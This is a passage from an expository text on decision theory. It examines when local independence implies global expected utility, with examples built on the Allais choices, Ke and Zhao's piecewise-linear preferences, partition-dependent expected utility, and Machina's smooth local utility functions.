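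If a weak order satisfies mixture continuity, we need to assume independence only for even-chance mixtures of lotteries that are close together. Herstein and Milnor's theorem holds for any mixture set, including a convex neighbourhood. If mixing two equally good lotteries with a third at even chances gives equally good lotteries whenever all three share a neighbourhood, the theorem gives full independence inside each neighbourhood. The extension proof then gives independence on the whole set, so the order has an expected utility representation.

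Convexity ensures that the small copies and the segments used in the argument stay inside the set. On a set with holes or missing corners, the extension from local to global independence can fail.

### Preferences that exist only at a distance

Without completeness, the theorem is false. Let the only prizes be nothing and $100, so that each lottery is a probability of winning the $100. Suppose a person finds one probability at least as good as another only if the two are equal or the first is larger by at least 0.5. The person then cannot compare two different probabilities that are less than 0.5 apart.

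Suppose a person considers one chance of winning $100 at least as good as another exactly when the two are equal or the first is higher by at least 0.5. This relation is transitive, and it satisfies strong continuity because equality and a gap of at least 0.5 are both preserved in the limit. In any neighbourhood narrower than 0.5, each chance is comparable only with itself. Independence holds there trivially, because mixing two different chances with the same third chance never makes them equal. But independence fails on the whole set of lotteries. The person prefers a sure $100 to nothing, yet if each is given a weight of 0.4 and the remaining weight goes to nothing, they cannot compare the resulting 40% chance with no chance.

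The proof fails where it infers that an unacceptable step makes things worse. Ten steps, each raising the probability of winning $100 by 0.1, lead from nothing to a sure $100. The person cannot compare the lotteries at the two ends of any step, yet prefers the sure $100 to nothing.

The other half of the argument still holds. If the move from q to p can be made in small steps that are each acceptable, transitivity alone makes p at least as good as q. Violations of independence come only from preferences between distant lotteries that no local preference supports, so incompleteness need not lead to one. The person who insists on both a higher average payout and a smaller chance of winning nothing satisfies independence in full, although they leave many pairs unranked at every distance.

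Local completeness is also enough. If each lottery has a neighbourhood in which the person satisfies independence and can compare any two lotteries, then an unacceptable step is again a step to a worse lottery, and the proof still works. It follows that the person can compare any two lotteries, however far apart.

That helps a theorist who thinks that people can always compare similar gambles but doubts that they can compare very different ones, as completeness requires. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought it "very dubious" whether completeness was an appropriate idealisation, according to *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*. Robert Aumann, who gave the first systematic treatment of expected utility without completeness in 1962, thought that all the axioms were unrealistic as descriptions of people, but he singled out completeness as hard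 to accept even as a standard for rational choice.

### Differences too small to notice

The proof needs transitivity because, without it, independence can hold in every small neighbourhood and still fail globally. For example, someone might ignore differences of five percentage points or less in the chance of winning $100. They can compare any two chances, and their preferences satisfy strong continuity but not transitivity. In a neighbourhood narrower than five points they are indifferent between all lotteries, so independence holds there. But they prefer a 50% chance to a 44% chance. If each is mixed half and half with a certainty of winning nothing, the chances become 25% and 22%, and they are indifferent between them.

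This person's strict preferences are transitive, but their indifference is not. Mixing turns one of their preferences into a tie but never reverses it. In a more extreme case, mixing does reverse preferences. Suppose a person prefers the larger of two chances of winning $100 if the chances differ by less than 0.5, prefers the smaller if they differ by more, and is indifferent if they differ by exactly 0.5. Within a small neighbourhood, they always prefer the larger chance. Across the whole range, they prefer a 40% chance to nothing, an 80% chance to a 40% chance, and nothing to an 80% chance. They also prefer nothing to a sure $100, but if each option is given a weight of 0.4 and mixed with nothing, they prefer the resulting 40% chance of $100 to nothing.

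Most alternatives to expected utility keep completeness and transitivity, as if independence were the only doubtful axiom. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) tested all the axioms together in the laboratory. Each subject chose 50 times how to spend a budget on three securities, each paying out in one of three equally likely cases. They then calculated how much the budgets would have to shrink for a subject's choices to be consistent with a given theory.

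Allowing for less than 5% shrinkage, 63.1% of subjects chose as if they had a continuous utility function that rose with their payoffs. Only 28.0% also respected stochastic dominance, which means preferring better chances of better prizes, and 16.1% fitted expected utility. For 85.1% of subjects, requiring a ranking that respects dominance reduced consistency from its perfect level by more than then requiring expected utility did.

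The proof does not assume stochastic dominance, so the 35% of subjects who failed only at that stage do not count against it. The 37% who failed at the first stage are a bigger problem, since their choices did not come close to fitting any complete and transitive ranking of this kind. The figures probably understate violations of independence, because only subjects who had passed the two earlier tests could fail on independence alone. Dembo and colleagues conclude that theories with complete but intransitive preferences cannot explain their data, because every subject whose choices were not perfectly consistent contradicted themselves directly over at least one pair of options, not just through longer cycles.

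### The Allais choices at every scale

The theorem implies that if someone with complete and transitive preferences violates independence at all, there is at least one lottery for which every neighbourhood, however small, contains a violation. Otherwise every lottery would have a neighbourhood in which independence held, and by the theorem it would hold for all lotteries.

The Allais choices show how this happens. The moves from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and from Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 are the same trade, which we can divide into a hundred equal smaller trades. Each one lowers the chance of $1 million by 0.11 percentage points, raises the chance of nothing by 0.01 points and raises the chance of $5 million by 0.1 points.

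A person with the usual Allais preferences ranks Gamble 1 above Gamble 2. If each of the hundred small trades between them left the person at least as well off, transitivity would make Gamble 2 at least as good as Gamble 1. So at least one of the small trades leaves the person worse off. Similarly, at least one of the small trades from Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 leaves the person better off. The person therefore rejects a small trade in one place that they would accept in another, even though it is only a hundredth the size of the original trade. The same is true if we divide the original trade into a million parts.

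We can also bring the two places together by shifting the small trade that makes things worse, in tiny moves, toward the one that makes things better. At some point the person's answer must change between one position and the next. This gives four lotteries, as close together as we like, with the same trade offered twice and accepted only once. No neighbourhood that satisfies independence can contain all four, because only the direction of a trade matters in such a neighbourhood. If we repeat this with smaller and smaller trades, the clusters of four accumulate at some lottery, and every neighbourhood of that lottery contains a violation. This limiting lottery lies in the narrow parallelogram with the four gambles at its corners, so it gives at most a 10% chance of $5 million.

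The same kind of search works for any violation of independence. If mixing with r changes the ranking of p and q, the theorem can be applied to just the triangle with corners p, q and r, because that triangle is convex. Local independence must then fail at some lottery inside the triangle or on its edge.

### Does the axiom fail only for large changes?

Therefore, if a person with complete and transitive preferences violates independence, they must violate it somewhere among lotteries that are close together. Ke and Zhao's scaled-down Allais choices are consistent with this. A person who makes the original Allais choices can satisfy independence in the scaled-down ones, and around most lotteries, but not around every lottery.

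Independence can fail on the whole set of lotteries even if it holds near every lottery but one. Suppose someone assigns a utility of 0 to winning nothing, 0.8 to $1 million and 1 to $5 million, ranks lotteries by expected utility, and adds a bonus of 0.05 if the $1 million is certain. Gamble 1 is then worth 0.85 and Gamble 2 is worth 0.812, while Gamble 3 is worth 0.088 and Gamble 4 is worth 0.1, so the person makes the usual Allais choices. Yet every lottery except the sure million has a neighbourhood that excludes the sure million, and independence holds there because the bonus never applies.

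Independence fails in every neighbourhood of the sure million, however small. The person prefers the sure million to a lottery that pays $1 million with chance 0.999 and $5 million otherwise, because they value the first at 0.85 and the second at 0.8002. Mixing each option half and half with that lottery turns the sure million into a lottery worth 0.8001 and leaves the other option unchanged, so the preference reverses. The original preference also means that the person turns down a lottery that never pays less than $1 million and might pay more.

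This is a simple version of the model that Andreoni and Sprenger favoured. Its oddities are hard to avoid in a theory where independence fails only at certainty. The lotteries other than the sure prizes form a convex set. If each of them had a neighbourhood in which independence held, independence would hold throughout that set, and mixture continuity would extend it to the sure prizes. A theory that gives up independence only at certainty must therefore give up mixture continuity too. In any case, many of Jain and Nielsen's subjects also violated independence away from certainty.

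The person who ignores differences of five points or less satisfies independence among nearby lotteries and violates it only among distant ones. But this person is indifferent between all nearby lotteries, and their indifference is not transitive. A theorist who wants independence to hold exactly for small changes and fail for large ones has to accept a similar failure of transitivity or give up completeness.

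Violations of independence can become negligible as lotteries get closer, even if they never disappear. The person whose indifference curves are circles around the "nothing" corner of the triangle violates independence in every neighbourhood of every lottery. Two equally good lotteries lie on the same arc, and their half-and-half mixture lies inside it, closer to the corner, so it is worse than both. If the two lotteries are 0.1 apart in the triangle, the mixture's squared distance from the corner is 0.0025 less than theirs. If they are 0.01 apart, the difference is 0.000025. Lotteries a tenth as far apart typically differ in value by about a tenth as much, but the violation is only a hundredth as large.

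Machina (1985), in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations*, notes that the expected utility ranking that approximates a smooth preference at one lottery will typically not match it exactly over any open neighbourhood. He can still recover the ranking of two distant lotteries by adding up the approximations along the straight path between them. In the extension proof, every step along the path is ranked the same way, so one step is enough to rank the two ends. With smooth preferences in general, the direction of preference may change along the path, so the ranking of the two ends depends on the sum.

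## Local conditions that give independence only region by region

For a weak order, neighbourhood independence implies the full axiom, so a theorist who wants to permit the Allais choices but keep some independence among similar lotteries needs a weaker condition. Ke and Zhao (*Journal of Mathematical Economics*, 2024) weaken independence itself and require the weaker version around every lottery. Other theorists keep independence at full strength but require it only inside regions they choose in advance. Both approaches give expected utility within each region, but comparing lotteries from different regions is harder.

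### Mixing only with the lottery at the centre

Weak local independence requires every lottery z to have a neighbourhood such that, for any p and q in it and any weight α strictly between 0 and 1, p is at least as good as q exactly when αp + (1−α)z is at least as good as αq + (1−α)z.

Ke and Zhao give an example with two prizes, where a lottery is just a chance x of one of them. A person's utility is |x − 0.01|, so they like a chance better the further it is from 1%. Giving a chance weight α in a mixture with 1% multiplies its distance from 1% by α, so the ranking doesn't change. Every other chance z has a neighbourhood that excludes 1%, where the person either always prefers higher chances or always prefers lower ones. Mixing with z preserves that ranking too, so weak local independence holds everywhere.

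Full independence fails in every neighbourhood of 1%. Chances of 0.9% and 1.1% are equally good, but mixing each half and half with 1.1% turns the first into 1%, the worst chance of all, and leaves the second at 1.1%. The same happens if we mix 0.99% and 1.01% with 1.01%. Weak local independence permits this because the mixing partner is not 1%.

*Behavioral Neural Networks* (Ke, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) interprets this utility function as a bias toward certainty. The bias is extreme. If the prizes are $100 and nothing, the person would rather have nothing for certain than a free 1% chance of $100.

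A less extreme example fits Allais's idea about security. Suppose someone assigns utilities of 0, 0.8 and 1 to nothing, $1 million and $5 million, and adds a security bonus to a lottery's expected utility. The bonus is 0.06 if the chance of nothing is at most 0.5%. Above that, it falls by 0.04 for each percentage point until it disappears at 2%. Gambles 1 to 4 are then worth 0.86, 0.852, 0.088 and 0.1, so the person makes the usual Allais choices. Unlike the person who adds a bonus only for a sure million, this person ranks lotteries continuously and always prefers better chances of better prizes.

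Independence holds around every lottery except those whose chance of nothing is exactly 0.5% or 2%. Suppose z has a 2% chance of nothing. Mixing a nearby lottery with z moves its chance of nothing toward 2% without crossing it, and multiplies its difference in value from z by α. This holds on both sides of 2%, so mixing two nearby lotteries with z preserves their ranking. Mixing them with a different lottery can move one of them past 2%, where the bonus stops changing, and their ranking may then reverse.

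### Building a region

Ke and Zhao prove that if a weak order satisfies continuity and weak local independence, the set of lotteries divides into closed regions, and inside each one an expected utility function represents the ranking. Continuity here means that, for any lottery, the lotteries at least as good as it form a closed set, and so do those at most as good. They also prove that there are only finitely many local utility functions once each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The person with the security bonus has three regions but only two local utility functions. In the probability triangle, the indifference lines have slope 4 in the regions where the bonus is constant or absent, and slope 24 in the region where it shrinks.

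The proof builds each region by adding corners one at a time. With three prizes, it goes as follows.

1. Start with any lottery a. Choose b in a's neighbourhood, and then c in the neighbourhoods of both a and b, but not on the line through them.
2. Draw a tiny copy of the triangle abc with one corner at c, small enough to lie in all three neighbourhoods. Mixing two lotteries from the tiny triangle with a, b or c preserves their ranking. Mixing them first with c keeps them inside the tiny triangle, and mixing the results with a then amounts to mixing the originals with a lottery between a and c. The ranking therefore survives mixing with the tiny triangle's other corners, and by the same reasoning with every lottery inside it. So independence holds in the tiny triangle.
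3. Stretch the tiny triangle until it reaches b. Any short step in the stretched part is a copy of a step in the tiny triangle, shrunk toward b, and mixing with b preserves the ranking of the two ends. Steps in the same direction are therefore ranked the same way throughout, and joining short steps extends independence to the whole stretched shape, as it did for neighbourhood independence. Stretching again to reach a gives the full triangle abc.

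The starting lottery is at a corner of the region instead of in the middle, so it can lie on the border between several regions. In the two-prize example, the construction gives one segment running up from 1% and another running down from it, but none with 1% in its interior.

The number of regions is finite. If there were infinitely many, they would accumulate at some lottery a. Near a, each region must be a slice with its tip at a, because weak local independence keeps every straight path out of a in a single region for some distance. Infinitely many slices would then cross one side of a small square around a, and their crossings would accumulate at some point on that side. But a path along the side can leave that point in only two directions, and in each direction it stays in one region for some distance. So at most two regions can cross the side near that point, which is a contradiction.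 With more prizes, the same argument uses the faces of a cube and removes one dimension at a time.

### Kinks in the indifference curves

Preferences of this kind usually have no differentiable utility function. Suppose two neighbouring regions have indifference lines with different slopes, and a differentiable function V represents the preference. At any point on the border, V has zero derivative along both regions' indifference lines. Since these lines have different directions, the derivative is zero in every direction. V is therefore constant along the border, which makes the border an indifference line for both regions. Their lines then have the same slope, which contradicts the assumption.

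Ke and Zhao conclude that if no local utility function is constant, a differentiable representation is possible only when every local utility function is some function U or its reverse, 1 − U. Their two-prize example is such a case, and squaring |x − 0.01| gives a differentiable function, (x − 0.01)², that preserves the ranking. The preferences of the person with the security bonus have no differentiable representation, because lines of slope 4 meet lines of slope 24. Weak local independence therefore overlaps little with Machina's theory, which assumes a smooth function.

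In both theories, if every local utility function respects stochastic dominance, then so does the whole preference. Along the straight path from a lottery to one that dominates it, each short step is an improvement under the local utility function there, so by transitivity the dominating lottery is preferred. A theorist can therefore check dominance one region at a time.

### Matching the regions to one another

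Weak local independence does not restrict how a person compares distant lotteries, so the separate expected utility functions may not fit together. Ke and Zhao draw a utility curve with this problem, and a similar one is easy to write down. Let x be the chance of winning $100, and let a person's utility be

- 0.5 − x for chances up to 50%,
- x − 0.5 for chances from 50% to 75%, and
- 4(x − 0.5)² for chances above 75%.

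Weak local independence holds because utility near 50% is the distance from 50%, and everywhere else it either rises or falls steadily. Independence also holds within each of the ranges 0 to 50% and 50% to 100%, because with two prizes it requires only that the person always prefers a higher chance of a given prize or always prefers a lower one.

But no increasing transformation can make this function piecewise linear, because straightening the curve above 75% would bend the line below 50%. A 25% chance and a 75% chance both have utility 0.25, and a 14% chance and an 80% chance both have utility 0.36. The midpoint of 14% and 25% is 19.5%, which has utility 0.305, while the midpoint of 75% and 80% is 77.5%, which has utility 0.3025.

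Ke and Zhao exclude such cases by starting from a condition called bi-independence. It requires that if z and z′ are equally good, then p is at least as good as q exactly when αp + (1−α)z is at least as good as αq + (1−α)z′. For a weak order, bi-independence is equivalent to independence. Setting z′ = z gives independence, and applying independence twice gives bi-independence.

Weak local bi-independence, the local version of the condition, requires that any two equally good lotteries z and z′ have neighbourhoods such that the condition holds for every p in the neighbourhood of z and every q in the neighbourhood of z′. Setting z′ = z again gives weak local independence. The person in the last example violates this local condition at 25% and 75%, because the mismatch shrinks but never disappears as we look closer to these chances.

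Ke and Zhao's main theorem is that a preference satisfies weak order, continuity and weak local bi-independence if and only if it can be represented by a continuous function that is linear on each of finitely many regions. This function is not unique, because applying any increasing, continuous, piecewise linear transformation to it gives another.

The name "weak local bi-independence" is slightly misleading, because p is close to z and q is close to z′, but p and q may lie at opposite ends of the triangle. Ke and Zhao's scaled-down Allais choices don't obviously support a condition on comparisons between very different lotteries, so the axiom needs a separate defence.

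### The best of several worst cases

Every continuous, finitely piecewise linear function can be written as a maximum of minimums. We sort some expected utility functions into groups, take the lowest value in each group, and then take the highest of these values. Ke and Zhao describe this as a game in which an optimistic self picks the group and a cautious self picks a function from it.

The person with the security bonus needs three functions:

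- U₁ gives nothing, $1 million and $5 million the utilities 0, 0.8 and 1.
- U₂ gives them −3.92, 0.88 and 1.08. This adds 0.08 to U₁ and takes away 0.04 for each percentage point of the chance of nothing.
- U₃ gives them 0.06, 0.86 and 1.06, which is U₁ plus the full bonus.

U₁ is in a group by itself, and U₂ and U₃ form the other group.

| | U₁ | U₂ | U₃ | Lower of U₂ and U₃ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
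| Gamble 1 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Gamble 2 | 0.812 | 0.852 | 0.872 | 0.852 | 0.852 |
| Gamble 3 | 0.088 | −3.392 | 0.148 | −3.392 | 0.088 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.1 | −3.42 | 0.16 | −3.42 | 0.1 |

The minimum caps the bonus at 0.06, and the maximum keeps it from becoming a penalty when getting nothing is likely. Some familiar models need only one group. For example, if a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain, the value of a change x is the lower of x and 2x.

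The same functions can be written as neural networks. If n is the chance of nothing, the security bonus equals max{0.08 − 4n, 0} − max{0.02 − 4n, 0}. Each term is a neuron, a unit that outputs a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, or zero if that total is negative. Networks of such neurons compute exactly the continuous, finitely piecewise linear functions, so Ke and Zhao's theorem also characterises the preferences that these networks can represent. Ke and colleagues fitted such networks to data from a 2018 competition in predicting people's choices between lotteries. Networks whose first layer computed only standard expected utilities predicted about as well as a single expected utility function. Adding neurons for reference dependence and the certainty effect significantly reduced the prediction error. The certainty-effect neurons were active only when some prize had a chance above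 99%. *Logit neural-network utility* (Hsieh, Ke and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to choices that are partly random.

### Regions fixed in advance

Ke and Zhao derive the regions from the preference, whereas Scholz and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *Partition Dependent Expected Utility*, take them as given. The theorist divides the lotteries into convex cells and assumes independence only for mixtures within a cell. Each cell may have its own utility numbers for the prizes. A person compares lotteries from different cells by their expected utilities, each calculated with the numbers for that lottery's cell.

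How strong an assumption independence within each cell is depends on how the lotteries are divided. A single cell containing every lottery gives ordinary expected utility. If every lottery is its own cell, any ranking that a utility function can represent qualifies. In Dekel's theory the cells can be the indifference curves, and independence within a cell is then trivial because all its lotteries are equally good. The zero-risk model of Itzhak Gilboa, Stefania Minardi and Fan Wang, in which some prizes are unacceptable, is a more informative example. One cell contains the lotteries with no chance of an unacceptable prize, and the other contains the rest.

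Independence within cells does not make the utility numbers comparable across cells. To make them comparable, Scholz and Troccoli Moretti assume an axiom called parallel classes. It applies to lotteries p and p′ from one cell and q and q′ from another. If p is as good as q, and p′ is as good as q′, then αp + (1−α)p′ must be as good as αq + (1−α)q′.

Suppose that getting nothing is the unacceptable prize, and that in the cell with some chance of nothing, the utilities of nothing, $40 and $100 are 0, 0.6 and 1. In the safe cell, we first give $40 a utility of 0 and $100 a utility of 1. Suppose also that a sure $40 is as good as an 80% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, and that a safe lottery with a 25% chance of $100 and otherwise $40 is as good as a 90% chance of $100. To match these values, we must multiply the safe cell's utilities by 0.4 and add 0.8, so $40 gets 0.8 and $100 gets 1.2.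 The parallel classes condition guarantees that the lotteries in between match too. For example, a safe lottery with a 12.5% chance of $100 must be as good as an 85% chance of $100, and its new utility is 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.85.

### Chaining the cells

One cell's scale determines another's only if the two cells overlap over a range of the ranking. With many cells, we have to pass the scale from one to the next, and the order matters. Suppose cell R covers the whole ranking, Q covers only the lower half, and S only the upper half. Q and S meet at one level at most, so comparing them does not determine their relative scales. If we scale Q and then choose a scale for S arbitrarily, R has to match Q below the midpoint and S above it. R's value function will usually have a kink there, which expected utility does not allow.

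Scholz and Troccoli Moretti avoid this by always adding a cell that overlaps the part of the ranking already covered, if one remains, before a cell that only touches it. R therefore comes before S and fixes S's scale. When a new cell overlaps several earlier ones, a chain of overlapping cells connects them, so they all imply the same scale for the new cell.

Ulrich Schmidt used similar axioms in 2001 for a related theory, in which a prize's utility may depend on the lottery that offers it. According to Scholz and Troccoli Moretti, he thought it obvious that the axiom makes the cells' utilities compatible, and did not prove it. They found that this step needed the most care.

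### Continuity within and across cells

In their main theorem, Scholz and Troccoli Moretti assume mixture continuity only for comparisons within a cell. They add a separability condition, which ensures that some real-valued function represents the whole ranking. These assumptions are not quite enough. Suppose someone ranks lotteries by expected utility, with utilities 0, 0.6 and 1 for nothing, $40 and $100, but breaks ties in favour of a sure $40. If the sure $40 forms one cell and all other lotteries form another, all the theorem's axioms hold. Parallel classes is trivial across the two cells because no other lottery is exactly as good as the sure $40. But the sure $40 would need a value above 0.6 and below every number greater than 0.6, which is impossible.

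Mixture continuity must therefore hold whenever the two lotteries being mixed are in the same cell, even if the lottery they are compared with is in a different cell. The tie-breaker violates this condition, because a gamble for $100 is better than the sure $40 only at chances strictly above 60%. The condition still allows a lottery's value to jump at the border between cells, as it does in the zero-risk example when the chance of winning nothing falls to zero.

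The chaining argument then works with finitely many prizes and cells, but it can fail with infinitely many cells, even if the whole ranking is continuous, which Scholz and Troccoli Moretti assume in their second version of the theorem. For example, let each cell contain the lotteries with a given chance x of winning nothing, and let y be the chance of winning $100. Suppose a person ranks lotteries by 1/x + y, and treats all lotteries with x = 0 as equally good and better than the rest.

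This ranking is continuous and satisfies independence in each cell and parallel classes. The values in neighbouring cells overlap. For example, they run from 2 to 2.5 when the chance of nothing is 50%, and from about 2.22 to 2.77 when it is 45%. Chaining these overlaps forces any representation to equal 1/x + y, up to the choice of zero and unit. Since 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks, no number is large enough for the lotteries with no chance of nothing. The theorem needs an extra condition to rule this out.

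Thin cells like these also make the utility numbers less meaningful. In the cell where the chance of getting nothing is 20%, we can add 1 to the utilities of $40 and $100 and subtract 4 from the utility of getting nothing. Every lottery in the cell keeps the same expected utility, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so the utility numbers for such a cell do not measure how much worse getting nothing is than getting $40.

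### Cells defined by the list of prizes

Dong and Mononen (2026), in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*, require independence only among lotteries with the same possible prizes. They link these groups of lotteries with an axiom called branch cancellation. If two lotteries give the same prize with the same chance, replacing it with the same new prize in both must not change their ranking, as long as the shared prize differs from all their other prizes before and after the change. Together with a dominance condition and unbounded utility for money, these axioms imply that a person values a risky lottery at its expected utility minus a penalty that depends only on the number of possible prizes.

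This can explain the Allais choices. Suppose the utilities are again 0, 0.8 and 1, and the amount subtracted is 0 for one prize, 0.01 for two and 0.02 for three. Gamble 1 has one prize and is worth 0.8, while Gamble 2 has three and is worth 0.812 − 0.02 = 0.792, so the person prefers Gamble 1. Gambles 3 and 4 have two prizes each, so the same amount is subtracted from both, and the person prefers Gamble 4 for its higher expected utility. Branch cancellation does not rule out these choices, because the $1 million that Gambles 1 and 2 share with chance 0.89 is also the prize in the remaining 0.11 of Gamble 1.

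Independence within a cell has no consequences for a sure prize, which is the only lottery in its cell, so sure prizes need an additional axiom. Dong and Mononen do not assume continuity in probabilities for this model, and a lottery's value drops when any new prize becomes possible, however small its chance. The person in the example would therefore take a sure $1 million over a lottery that pays at least $1 million and has a 0.001 chance of paying $5 million, as would the person who adds a bonus only for a sure million. Dong and Mononen's dominance condition permits this choice because the condition applies only to lotteries with the same list of probabilities.

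## Smooth preferences and local utility functions

Theories that divide the lotteries into regions keep independence exactly, but only inside each region. Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, gave up the axiom everywhere and assumed instead that a smooth function V represents the person's ranking. Just as a small enough piece of a smooth curve is almost straight, a smooth V is almost linear in the probabilities among lotteries close to a given one. A function that is linear in the probabilities gives an expected utility ranking, so the person behaves almost like an expected utility maximiser near every lottery, with utilities that may change from one lottery to the next.

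### The local utility function

Machina writes F and G for lotteries. Let F(x) and G(x) be the chances that they give the prize x. He assumes that every lottery F has a function U(x; F) for which

V(G) − V(F) = Σ U(x; F) × (G(x) − F(x)) + error,

where the sum runs over the prizes. The sum is the difference between the expected utilities of G and F, calculated with the utilities U(x; F). This function is the local utility function at F.

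Any V satisfies the formula unless we limit the error. Machina measures the distance between two lotteries by the area between their cumulative distributions, which plot the chance of getting x or less against x. A sure 1.6 and a sure 1.7 are 0.1 apart, while a sure 1.6 and a 50% chance of 4 are 2 apart. V is Fréchet differentiable at F if the error divided by the distance shrinks to zero as G approaches F, whether G's probabilities change, its prizes change slightly, or both.

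Like an ordinary utility function, a local utility function is unique only up to an added constant and a positive scale factor. Adding a constant to U(x; F) has no effect because the differences G(x) − F(x) sum to zero. Replacing V with an increasing transformation of it, which represents the same ranking, multiplies each local utility function by a positive number.

### Mean minus a tenth of the variance

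Suppose prizes range from 0 to 4, in thousands of dollars, and a person ranks lotteries by V = mean − 0.1 × variance. Let μ be a lottery's mean and s the expected value of its squared prize. The variance is s − μ², so V = μ − 0.1s + 0.1μ².

To find the local utility function at F, we replace a tiny share ε of F with a sure x and see how fast V changes. The mean changes by ε(x − μ), s changes by ε(x² − s), and μ² changes by about 2με(x − μ). Dividing the change in V by ε gives

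(x − μ) − 0.1(x² − s) + 0.2μ(x − μ).

Terms without x are the same for every prize, so we can drop them. This leaves

U(x; F) = x − 0.1x² + 0.2μx.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2015), in *Stochastic Dominance Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, point out that statisticians use the same calculation to get what they call an influence curve, which measures how much an estimate changes when a few observations at x are added to the data.

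In this example the error is exactly 0.1 times the square of the difference between the two means. That difference never exceeds the distance between the lotteries, so the error divided by the distance is at most 0.1 times the distance. This ratio shrinks to zero as the distance does, so V is Fréchet differentiable.

These preferences violate independence. A sure 1.6 has no variance, so its value is 1.6. A 50% chance of 4 has mean 2 and variance 4, so its value is 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.6, and the person is indifferent between the two. Mixing each half and half with a sure 0 gives a 50% chance of 1.6 and a 25% chance of 4. The first mixture has mean 0.8 and variance 0.64, so its value is 0.736. The second has mean 1 and variance 3, so its value is 0.70. The person therefore prefers the first mixture, although independence requires indifference.

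At a lottery with mean μ, a 50% chance of 4 has an expected local utility of 1.2 + 0.4μ, and a sure 1.6 has 1.344 + 0.32μ. The gamble's is higher by 0.08μ − 0.144, which is positive only when μ is above 1.8. Mixing with 0 lowers the mean, so this person becomes more averse to risk.

### Adding up small changes

To compare distant lotteries F and G, Machina adds up the approximations along the straight path between them. Write Fₐ for the mixture (1−a)F + aG, which moves from F to G as a rises from 0 to 1. Then

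V(G) − V(F) = ∫₀¹ Σ U(x; Fₐ) × (G(x) − F(x)) da.

Let F be a sure 1.6 and G a 50% chance of 4. The mean of Fₐ is 1.6 + 0.4a, so the expression inside the integral is 0.08(1.6 + 0.4a) − 0.144 = −0.016 + 0.032a. Moving toward G lowers the value until the halfway point and raises it afterward, and the integral is zero. The value is 1.596 at the halfway point and 1.6 at both ends, so the person also violates betweenness. On the path between the two lotteries mixed with 0, the expression is −0.04 + 0.008a, which is negative throughout and integrates to 0.70 − 0.736 = −0.036.

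With this formula, some properties of the local utility functions extend to the whole preference. For example, Machina proved that a smooth preference respects stochastic dominance exactly when all its local utility functions are increasing. If they are all increasing, then, as with Ke and Zhao's regions, no step toward a dominating lottery makes the person worse off, so the preference respects stochastic dominance. If instead U(x; F) is lower at some prize than at a smaller one, the person would rather replace a tiny share of F with the smaller prize than with the larger one, which violates stochastic dominance.

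In the example, U(x; F) has slope 1 − 0.2x + 0.2μ, which is at least 0.2 when no prize exceeds 4. If prizes could go up to 10, the slope would be negative for large prizes when the lottery's mean is low. For example, the person would prefer a 1% chance of 5 (worth about 0.025) to a 1% chance of 10 (worth 0.001).

The same argument works for risk aversion. A mean-preserving spread moves probability from the middle of a lottery to both sides without changing the average. If we move 0.1 of probability from a prize of 2, half to 1 and half to 3, the value changes by approximately 0.05 × (U(1; F) + U(3; F) − 2U(2; F)). This is never positive if U(x; F) is concave in x, meaning that equal increases in the prize add less and less utility. In the example it is −0.01 at every lottery. Machina proved that a smooth preference is averse to all mean-preserving spreads exactly when every local utility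 function is concave. He also showed that one person is more risk-averse than another, in a suitable sense, exactly when the first person's local utility functions are everywhere more concave.

The integral formula needs slightly more than Fréchet differentiability. Ai (2005), in *Smooth Nonexpected Utility without State Independence*, notes that it can fail unless V is absolutely continuous along the path, which means V's total change equals the integral of its slope. The formula holds if the local utility functions vary continuously. The results on dominance and risk aversion don't need absolute continuity, because by the mean value theorem some lottery on the path has a local utility function that gives V(G) − V(F) exactly. In the example, this lottery is halfway between the sure 1.6 and the gamble.

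### When all the local utilities agree

Suppose that all the local utility functions are the same up to scale and zero point, so that U(x; F) = k(F)u(x) + c(F), with k(F) positive. The constant drops out of the path formula, and u is the same at every step, so

V(G) − V(F) = (expected u under G − expected u under F) × ∫₀¹ k(Fₐ) da.

The last factor is positive, so the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected u. This is expected utility, and independence holds in full.

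Now suppose only that V is smooth, independence holds in some neighbourhood of every lottery, and no local utility function is constant. Within one neighbourhood, the person ranks lotteries by a single expected utility function, so every local utility function there is a rescaled version of it. A chain of overlapping neighbourhoods connects any two lotteries, so their local utility functions are also rescaled versions of each other, and the formula gives expected utility everywhere. This proof is shorter than the one without continuity, but it assumes more. It also implicitly assumes completeness and transitivity, because any ranking that a function V represents has both.

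The scale k(F) must be positive. The smooth function (x − 0.01)² represents the preferences of the person who likes a chance x better the further it is from 1%. Its local utility functions are all multiples of one function, but the multiple is negative when x is below 1% and positive when x is above 1%, so independence fails around 1%.

Every smooth preference has an approximation near each lottery, whether or not it satisfies independence. These approximations therefore place almost no restriction on how a person compares distant lotteries. Independence also requires the approximations at different lotteries to agree.

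### Fanning out

Smoothness alone does not predict the Allais choices, so Machina added an assumption, Hypothesis II, to explain them. Under this assumption, if one lottery stochastically dominates another, the local utility function at the better lottery is at least as concave at every prize. Indifference curves in the probability triangle then get steeper toward the upper left, which is the fanning out needed for the Allais choices. Gamble 1, a sure $1 million, dominates Gamble 3, so a person may reject a risk near Gamble 1 and accept the same risk near Gamble 3.

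Machina shows that Hypothesis II also explains the common ratio effect and an inconsistency in measured utilities. One way to measure a person's utilities assigns utility 0 to the amount 0 and utility 1 to some large amount M, fixes a probability p, and asks what sure amount the person finds as good as a chance p of M. That amount gets utility p, and further questions with the same p fill in the rest of the curve. For an expected utility maximiser, the curve doesn't depend on p, but Uday Karmarkar found in 1974 that higher values of p almost always gave higher curves. A higher p involves better lotteries, for which Hypothesis II implies that people are more risk-averse. They therefore accept smaller sure amounts in place of the gambles, which raises the curve.

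The mean-variance person has the opposite tendency. In the triangle for prizes of 0, 1.6 and 4, their indifference curve has slope 1.27 at a sure 0 and 0.88 at a sure 4. This person switches toward the safer option when both options are mixed with the worst prize, as did most of the violators in Jain and Nielsen's experiment. Those subjects' choices are evidence against Hypothesis II, but not against smoothness.

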